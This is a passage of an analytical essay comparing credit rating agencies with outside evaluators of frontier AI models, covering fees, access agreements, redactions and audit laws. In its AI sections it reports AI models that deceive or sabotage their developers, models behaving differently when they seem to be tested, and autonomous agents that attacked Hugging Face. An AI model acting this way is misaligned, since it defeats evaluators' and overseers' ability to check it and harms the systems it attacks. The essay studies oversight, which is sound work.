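This condition doesn't depend on who pays the fee. If β is 0.95, the agency stays honest as long as the work costs less than 95% of the fee. With the seven-year delay and 10% discount rate used earlier, β is about 0.51, so the work must cost less than about half the fee. The model also makes cheating unusually easy to detect. Investors would soon notice random ratings, but an agency that is generous only with doubtful deals is much harder to catch.

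Cole and Cooley argue that the real distortion comes from rules that tell investors which grades they may hold. Suppose a fund wants risk but is allowed to buy only AAA bonds. It will prefer an agency that labels a mixture of AAA and A bonds as AAA, because the mixture yields more. Everyone in the market knows what the label means and pays the right price, so the label undermines only the regulator's purpose. Agencies then compete to offer the mixture these funds prefer. The supply of very safe bonds had also shrunk. The number of American companies rated AAA fell from 60 in 1980 to four by 2014.

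The paper discloses that Cooley had been on the board of managers of S&P's ratings company and was a consultant to S&P. The argument shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, and it fits the banks' conduits and the life insurers described earlier. But capital rules treat all issuers alike, so they can't explain why Efing and Hau found better ratings for an agency's best clients. They also don't easily explain why the gap between S&P and Moody's closed once S&P began to charge issuers.

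Cole and Cooley's argument implies that ratings should be removed from regulation, and Congress did this for federal rules but not for those of state insurance regulators. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Mollengarden describes in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, required each federal agency to replace its references to ratings with its own standard of creditworthiness.

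### Did ratings improve after Dodd-Frank?

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that didn't default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more of a reputation to protect.

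This looks like the problem Mariano described, in which an agency's worry about its reputation distorts its ratings. After a scandal over generous ratings, an analyst takes less blame for being too harsh than for being too generous. But the effect of the new law is hard to separate from that of the scandal, since both gave agencies a reason to be cautious. The result is also in some tension with deHaan's finding that corporate ratings performed at least as well after the crisis as before. The two studies may disagree because they tested different things, and more caution will catch more failures but also produce more false alarms.

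Commercial mortgage securities are a more relevant test than corporate bonds, where the ratings had not failed. New agencies with no record of failed ratings entered that market after the crisis. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018), Flynn and Ghent found that the entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which became more generous as the entrants gained market share. Franken had aimed, among other things, to break up the dominance of the big three, but without a change in who chooses the agency, new competitors seem to have repeated the old pattern.

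### Private ratings for private credit

The largest test since then concerns private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks outside the public bond market. American life insurers have bought a lot of it, often with the private ratings described earlier. Their privately rated bonds have grown from $46bn to $481bn, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia, reported in Institutional Investor. Broader definitions of private credit give much larger totals.

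The Columbia researchers found that private ratings systematically understate risk, and that insurers may need up to $4.5bn more capital a year as a result, a little under 1% of the bonds' value. They also found that privately rated bonds were written down more often than comparable publicly rated ones.

KBRA (2026), the agency that has done well in commercial mortgages, responded with a paper subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". According to Private Equity Wire, KBRA argued that the findings about inflated ratings and undercapitalized insurers depend on assumptions that go beyond the data. KBRA has an obvious interest in the matter, but the capital figure does require assumptions about what rating each bond should have had.

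Some of the apparent inflation may instead reflect how hard privately rated bonds are to sell. In *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Drexler and Polacek (2026) tried to separate this difficulty from the risk of default. They estimated that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth three notches, and attributed a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling them rather than to hidden default risk. The extra yield that Gschossmann and colleagues found therefore probably overstates how much default risk the ratings conceal. Illiquidity less obviously explains the higher rate of write-downs.

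Illiquidity can also cause harm. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that ratings of loans held by American insurers may have been systematically inflated. It also saw a growing risk of fire sales, in which insurers under pressure all have to sell at once, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026). Insurers linked to private equity firms used private ratings for a quarter of their investments in 2024.

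Others think the danger is modest. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a think-tank paper that argues for a measured response, estimates that private credit made up roughly 6% of the assets in life insurers' general accounts in 2025. But a few insurers may hold far more than the average, and those would be the most likely to fail.

When the valuation office of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) compared private ratings with its own assessments of the same securities, it found the private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average. In August 2024 the NAIC gave the office the power to challenge a rating it considers an unreasonable measure of risk. The power was due to start in January 2026, but the NAIC delayed it, according to KBRA. In September 2026 the NAIC defended its record to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance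 Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes plans from the same month for new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance.

Insurers have meanwhile moved into newer structures such as rated note feeders, vehicles that issue rated notes and invest the proceeds in a private credit fund. Buying the notes usually requires an insurer to hold less capital than owning a share of the fund directly. *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Moody's warned in October 2026 that the credit risk in these structures is untested. Moody's competes with the agencies that rate such products, but its warning fits Hunt's argument about new securities.

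The official investigation that drew the most attention in late 2026 was a probe of insurers owned by the billionaire Mark Walter. It raised doubts about whether state regulators can keep up with the industry's ties to private equity, according to *Walter fallout tests state annuity regulators* (Cohen, 2026). The scrutiny centers on investments in affiliated businesses, so it provides little evidence about whether rating agencies face penalties for generous private ratings.

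Several of the conditions that contributed to the failure of mortgage ratings are present again. The loans are hard to value, agencies compete to rate them, and a bad rating may take years to show. Investors who trust ratings too readily seem to matter much less this time, because insurers want the rating mainly to reduce the capital they must hold, much as Cole and Cooley's argument predicts.

Having investors pay would not solve this problem. Drexler and Polacek describe private ratings as disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. That investor may want a generous grade as much as an issuer does. Public reputation is also weaker here than it was for mortgage bonds. Anyone could look up an AAA mortgage bond in 2007 and see later that it had failed, but an agency's private ratings are seen mostly by the insurers and regulators who use them. As in Frenkel's model, an agency can become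 known among its customers for leniency while the rest of the market has few grades by which to judge it.

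## How AI evaluators are chosen, paid and allowed to publish

Like credit rating agencies, the outside organizations that evaluate the most advanced AI models work largely from evidence the public never sees. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decide which evaluators get access and usually have some say over what the evaluators publish. Several of the best-known evaluators are funded mainly by donations, so they need access from developers more than money.

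### Test results and reviews

The simplest thing an evaluator produces is a test result, and it rarely gives a model a grade or a pass. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tests whether models deceive or work against the people in charge of them. Its *Scheming research* lists findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo compared with earlier models for strategic deception and sabotage, and on GPT-6 Astra, which Apollo tested over three days. Developers often include such results in a system card, a document published with a new model. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside teams use their own methods and reach their own assessment.

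A tester doesn't always need the developer's help, since anyone can buy access to a released model.

Evaluators also review a developer's own argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. One is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this with four narrower claims, including one about Anthropic's experience with earlier models. A reviewer can accept the conclusion and still think the evidence doesn't support it.

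Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

The developer decides what to do about a bad result. It might change the model, delay it, rewrite the safety argument or do nothing.

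### Who pays

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, relies on donations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes what its supporters' money made possible. As of 2025, METR had taken no payment from developers for its evaluations but had accepted free model access and computing credits. The credits matter because running thousands of tests on a large model is expensive.

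Apollo Research has had more mixed sources of income. In December 2024 it was still seeking long-term philanthropic commitments of at least a million dollars, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had also contracted it to build tests for deception, according to Apollo's first annual review (Apollo Research, 2024). Its website now also advertises a monitoring product called Watcher.

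Transluce, another nonprofit, is taking no payment from OpenAI for the work it agreed to do there in November 2026. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5bn and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's assessments at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

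Taxpayers fund government institutes, but the institutes still need developers to let them test unreleased models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. It named the American and British institutes as partners, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a commercial tester.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

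Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, so a dangerous one could do harm inside the company first. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own monitoring, which an evaluator can't judge by testing the model alone. Models can also sometimes tell when they're being tested. According to Apollo, testing just before release couldn't have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

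In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require METR to redact sensitive information. METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether the redacted material mattered to its findings.

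Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR fails a reasonable test of independence anyway. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The objection about authority is hard to dispute, because METR relies on an agreement with Anthropic, whereas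 the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have legal authority.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a defined task:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, flagged behavior |
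| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their written-out reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |

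The work is short-term so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

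Transluce's terms are stricter in one important way, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its testers, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

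Transluce itself says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list.

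OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some standards are starting to appear. For example, Transluce plans to report its working conditions in a format that the AI Evaluator Forum drew up.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has criticized Anthropic's safety arguments several times while depending on Anthropic for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared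 since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its first review, so it wrote a second review covering the expected changes. It advised readers to rely on the first.

In the best-known case, on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance weakens as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods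 would detect a higher risk.

This review came before the new access arrangement. Anthropic could have redacted it or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic's comments, but kept its conclusions.

However, Anthropic had left some material out of the public version of its report. METR read the internal version, which included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn METR's opinion of these examples but couldn't check it. METR relied only on the internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight.

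In November METR published two more documents, based on much greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

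Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the second document, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Outsiders were therefore less able to check METR's judgment, although its greater access gave it a better basis for that judgment.

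On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to anything it had observed in current models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

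### Who requires an outside evaluator

The most immediate demand comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an external auditor to do the same, by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

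Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its promise under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company can keep the promise by using evaluators who see only selected parts of its work.

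Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, none of which is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would not choose those evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

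California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but its leaked draft of a federal bill would have replaced significant parts of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

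The European Union goes further, through a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the code's second draft already included outside evaluation. The final version, from July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched for a qualified evaluator but found none. The developer appoints the evaluator, but the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts.

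## Where the comparison with AI evaluators holds and where it fails

METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't lose a fee when it reviews Anthropic harshly, and the most familiar complaint about rating agencies doesn't apply to it. But fees were only one cause of lax ratings, and several of the others are already present in AI testing.

| What weakened discipline in ratings | Does it hold for AI evaluators in late 2026? |
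|---|---|
| Pay depended on a favorable result | Not for the best-known nonprofits; it could, indirectly, for commercial auditors |
| A few large clients controlled much of the business | Yes, even more than in ratings |
| Careful raters could disagree about the product | Yes |
| The client chose the rater | Yes, though there is little sign yet of shopping for results |
| Buyers took grades at face value | Unclear; more likely if certificates replace detailed reports |
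| Rules guaranteed demand | Only just beginning |
| Errors surfaced rarely and together | Yes for catastrophic risks, no for many capabilities |

### Fees and access

On July 7, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, developers of the largest models with revenue above $500m must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. Under the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the findings.

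The Illinois rule has the same weakness as upfront fees for ratings, which had a similar purpose. The developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit clause doesn't stop it from switching to another one the next year. If an annual audit costs $2m (an invented figure) and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years, a harsh report puts up to $18m of later fees at risk. Firms that depend on audit fees could therefore face much the same pressure as the rating agencies did.

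For an evaluator funded by donations, access matters more than fees. Only six companies signed the White House accord, whereas a dozen banks arranged 80% of the subprime deals in the SEC's sample. In the earlier example of large issuers, an agency would gain 25 by pleasing one of four equal clients, at an expected cost of 10.

AI developers can also threaten to deny an evaluator access to unreleased models, training records and staff, a threat that companies selling ordinary bonds lacked. They can't easily stop an evaluator from testing a model that is already on sale.

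*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this dependence affects politics too. It objects that Apollo Research's published plan assumed regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results, when no such regulations existed. It also says that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against regulation. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement. Staff of Apollo and METR also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for stricter auditing. Even if the incentive exists, it hasn't stopped people at these organizations from arguing for tougher oversight.

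Friendship with a developer's staff could compromise an evaluator even without any threat. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticize them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But contact with staff also makes an audit better informed. Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them.

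The record so far is better than one would expect from these incentives. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But this example involves only one developer, which was publicly promoting outside scrutiny at the time. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would respond if an evaluator's finding threatened an important product launch.

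### Hard questions and a choice of evaluators

Two AI evaluators rarely run the same assessment on the same model, so there is little data on how much evaluators disagree. They probably disagree a lot about the hardest questions, such as whether a developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, because there is no agreed way to answer them. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, thinks the science of evaluation is too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

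This disagreement lets developers shop for a favorable evaluation, as it let issuers of complex securities shop for a favorable rating. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies may "opinion-shop" for lax evaluations, which could start a race to the bottom. It adds that large companies can shape the field by deciding which auditors get privileged access. These are predictions based mainly on other kinds of auditing, and there is no well-documented case yet of a developer hiding a bad evaluation and publishing a better one.

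A developer may not need to hide anything if it can choose what assessors examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. OpenAI's four assessors also have different tasks, which makes sense for broader coverage but means that readers can't compare how strict they are.

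A shortage of evaluators limits shopping for now. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to narrow the field considerably, because financial auditors often lack technical knowledge and AI researchers often lack audit experience or independence. The accord and the Illinois law will attract new firms, and Brundage and colleagues want the field to grow quickly without a loss of quality. Commercial mortgage ratings became more generous as new agencies entered the market after 2008, and the same could happen with AI evaluations.

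### Readers who trust the result, and rules that require it

A buyer of mortgage bonds could read the AAA rating and nothing else. An AI evaluator's report usually sets out its methods, results and doubts, and seldom ends in a grade, so it is harder to mislead someone who reads it carefully. But many customers will see only a line about the evaluation in an advertisement or a contract. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator tests a narrow set of controls and reports favorably, and customers mistake this for an endorsement of the whole system.

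AI evaluations also have no equivalent of the extra interest that wary bond buyers could demand. A business that distrusts a safety evaluation can choose another AI model, but it has little reason to do so when most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Insurance could put a price on catastrophic AI risks. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging these risks, but independent verification could give them one. An insurer loses money if it relies on a lax evaluator, so it should care whether a report is strict or lenient. That incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns.

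Rules can make an evaluation valuable even if nobody trusts it, as Partnoy argued about ratings. American rules don't yet do much of this for AI. Under the accord, companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Illinois requires an audit but not a favorable result. A developer would still prefer one, because it must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days and send it to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

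California considered a rule much closer to Partnoy's regulatory licence. An early version of its SB 813 would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A certificate would have been worth a lot of money to a developer facing a $1bn claim, even if nobody trusted it, so developers would have had reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

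The version legislators passed calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A register can keep out incompetent firms, but the SEC's list of recognized rating agencies also protected the firms already on it, some of which stayed on it after thousands of ratings had failed.

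### Errors that surface within months

Mortgage ratings could be wrong for years before anyone knew. But if an AI evaluator concludes that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a user or a rival tester may prove the evaluator wrong within weeks of the model's release. Failures also become public quickly. In early August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covered both OpenAI's account of how its agents had coordinated in the Hugging Face incident and reports of further hacks by AI agents.

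This is probably the biggest advantage that AI evaluators have over the rating agencies. Comparing the gain from laxity with its expected cost, as in the simplified example for rating agencies, gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose that an evaluator gains 1 a year by going easy on developers, and that its good name is worth 20 in future access, donations and contracts. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

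Suppose first that only a catastrophe can reveal an evaluator's laxity, and that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss from being lax is then 0.2, well below the gain.

Now suppose that the evaluator also makes smaller claims, which outsiders check every three months. If each check has a 5% chance of revealing the laxity, the chance over a year is 18.5%. The effect depends on how much of its name the evaluator loses when a check catches it:

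| How laxity comes to light | Expected cost per year | Compared with catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | 0.20 | |
| Quarterly checks too; being caught costs a tenth of the name | 0.57 | 3 times |
| Quarterly checks too; being caught costs a quarter of the name | 1.13 | 6 times |
| Quarterly checks too; being caught costs the whole name | 3.87 | 19 times |

With a gain of 1, the quarterly checks keep the evaluator strict if it loses at least 22% of its reputation when caught.

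However, this works only if the evaluator applies one standard to everything. It could be careful about claims that outsiders can check, such as whether a model can write working malware, and lax about claims they can't, such as whether the developer would notice a model working against it. Outside checks would never catch the laxity, so the expected loss from it would fall back to 0.2. Hunt made a similar point about Moody's ratings of company bonds and CDOs.

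Checks also need a definite claim to test. A prediction that a model will complete fewer than 10% of a set of tasks can be clearly wrong, but a judgment that the risk is "low" can hardly be shown wrong until a disaster happens. Even an incident may not count against the evaluator. Apollo may well be right that testing just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, but an evaluator that had done a poor job could make the same argument.

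### Problems that the rating agencies didn't have

The agencies had decades of data on corporate bond defaults and could at least check their ratings against it. AI evaluators have no record of catastrophes to check their forecasts against. If an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the true figure is 1%, there is still about a 90% chance that none happens in ten years, in which case the evaluator's record would look perfect even though its estimate was ten times too low.

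AI systems also change faster than mortgage securities. Once a bank had sold a mortgage security, the loans behind it stayed largely the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

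AI evaluators still depend heavily on what developers tell them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is technically possible yet. A rating agency also relied on data from the issuer, but it could in principle have sent someone to check the borrowers' incomes.

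Unlike a mortgage, an AI model can behave differently because it is being examined. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models behaved differently on the same task depending on who the user appeared to be (Krywko). Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are getting harder to spot because the user's identity, which sometimes appeared in older models' written reasoning, no longer appears in that of newer ones.

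If models behave better when they are being tested, every evaluator's results may be too favorable in the same way, however honest the evaluators are. Moody's, S&P and Fitch shared this kind of error when all three underestimated a national fall in house prices. Hiring a second or third evaluator doesn't correct the error unless the added evaluator uses a different method. Once the error is discovered, developers and the public might also have no evaluator with a clean record to turn to. The same lack of alternatives helped the rating agencies survive.

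A large enough catastrophe could also leave no market in which to punish anyone. Reputation deters laxity only if a strict evaluator would be better off afterwards than a lax one. If the disaster destroys the whole industry or more, both lose everything, and the threat of disaster doesn't affect which standard they choose. In the example above, the catastrophe then no longer counts against laxity. For the evaluator that loses a quarter of its reputation when a quarterly check catches it, the expected loss from laxity falls from 1.13 to 0.93, which is less than the gain. Reputation therefore deters laxity least where the harm would be greatest, though evaluators also have ordinary reasons to want to prevent a disaster.

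### The debate over the comparison

The comparison with rating agencies predates most AI evaluators. Clark and Hadfield raised it as an objection to their own proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They wanted governments to set safety goals, license private regulators, and require every AI company to hire one. The regulators would compete for the companies' business. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

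They called the agencies' failure in the mortgage crisis a "cautionary tale" and blamed it largely on the lack of government oversight. The SEC had given the agencies official status without supervising them, and had shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. Clark and Hadfield drew three lessons:

- Governments must supervise private regulators, with enough money to do it and enough independence to resist capture.
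- They must protect competition, if necessary by limiting market shares, because Moody's and S&P dominate the ratings market.
- They must be able to take a license away. This was never a believable threat against the big agencies, because so many rules and contracts relied on their ratings.

A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), keeps the argument about liability and oversight. In the journal version, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present private regulators as an answer to two problems: legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, and standards written by industry lack democratic control.

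The first and third lessons fit the history of the agencies well. The second is doubtful, because Lo's model and the evidence from commercial mortgages suggest that more competition can make ratings laxer. Clark and Hadfield accept that without strong oversight private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards, and they cite S&P's behavior after it withdrew ratings as an example. They propose that the government judge private regulators by results. That could work for the commercial drones in their main example, because accidents would happen often enough to measure. It would work much less well for catastrophes, which are so rare that a regulator with a clean record may only have been lucky.

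*Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such a market, assumes that the government can make every AI company work with at least one private regulator. The US government doesn't yet have that power over frontier AI.

When California was considering private certifiers for AI in 2025, a commentator in The Dispatch likened them to rating agencies and asked whether they risked "another 2008". But the commentator also thought that private bodies might keep up with the technology better than the government.

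The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their own verifiers. It discusses proposals in which the state licenses private verifiers, which then compete for developers' business. These include Hadfield's regulatory markets, a version by the policy writer Dean Ball and model legislation from the nonprofit Fathom. The objection applies even more strongly to the White House accord, which has no licensing.

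Supporters of AI audits usually compare them with financial audits rather than credit ratings. The Transparency Coalition, which helped legislators in several states with these laws, says that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron. But Andersen had a famous name to protect and still approved Enron's accounts, so the fear of ruin didn't keep it strict. Andersen's clients could also switch to untainted rivals, which Moody's clients couldn't do.

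Both comparisons are useful because evaluators do two kinds of work. When they check whether a developer followed its own safety policy, as in the Illinois audits, they resemble financial auditors, because the records exist and an outsider with access can check them. When they judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster, they resemble rating agencies, because they are forecasting a rare event that may not happen for years, if at all. A developer can pass the first kind of test and still be dangerous if its policy was too weak.

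### Which rating reforms would carry over

If someone else chose the evaluator, the developer would lose its main source of leverage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that auditors whom the developer did not select get access to a model before its full release. This resembles the Franken amendment for structured finance. In AI, such a system would probably need a law, because an assigned evaluator can do little if the developer refuses access. A board that assigned evaluators could judge within months how accurate they were about capabilities, but not about catastrophic risks.

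Pooled funding looks easier to arrange. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the new law, and a similar levy could pay for evaluations. An evaluator would then be paid from the pool regardless of what it wrote about any one company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under review. But evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation, so for nonprofits such as METR the reform matters only if it comes with a legal right of access.

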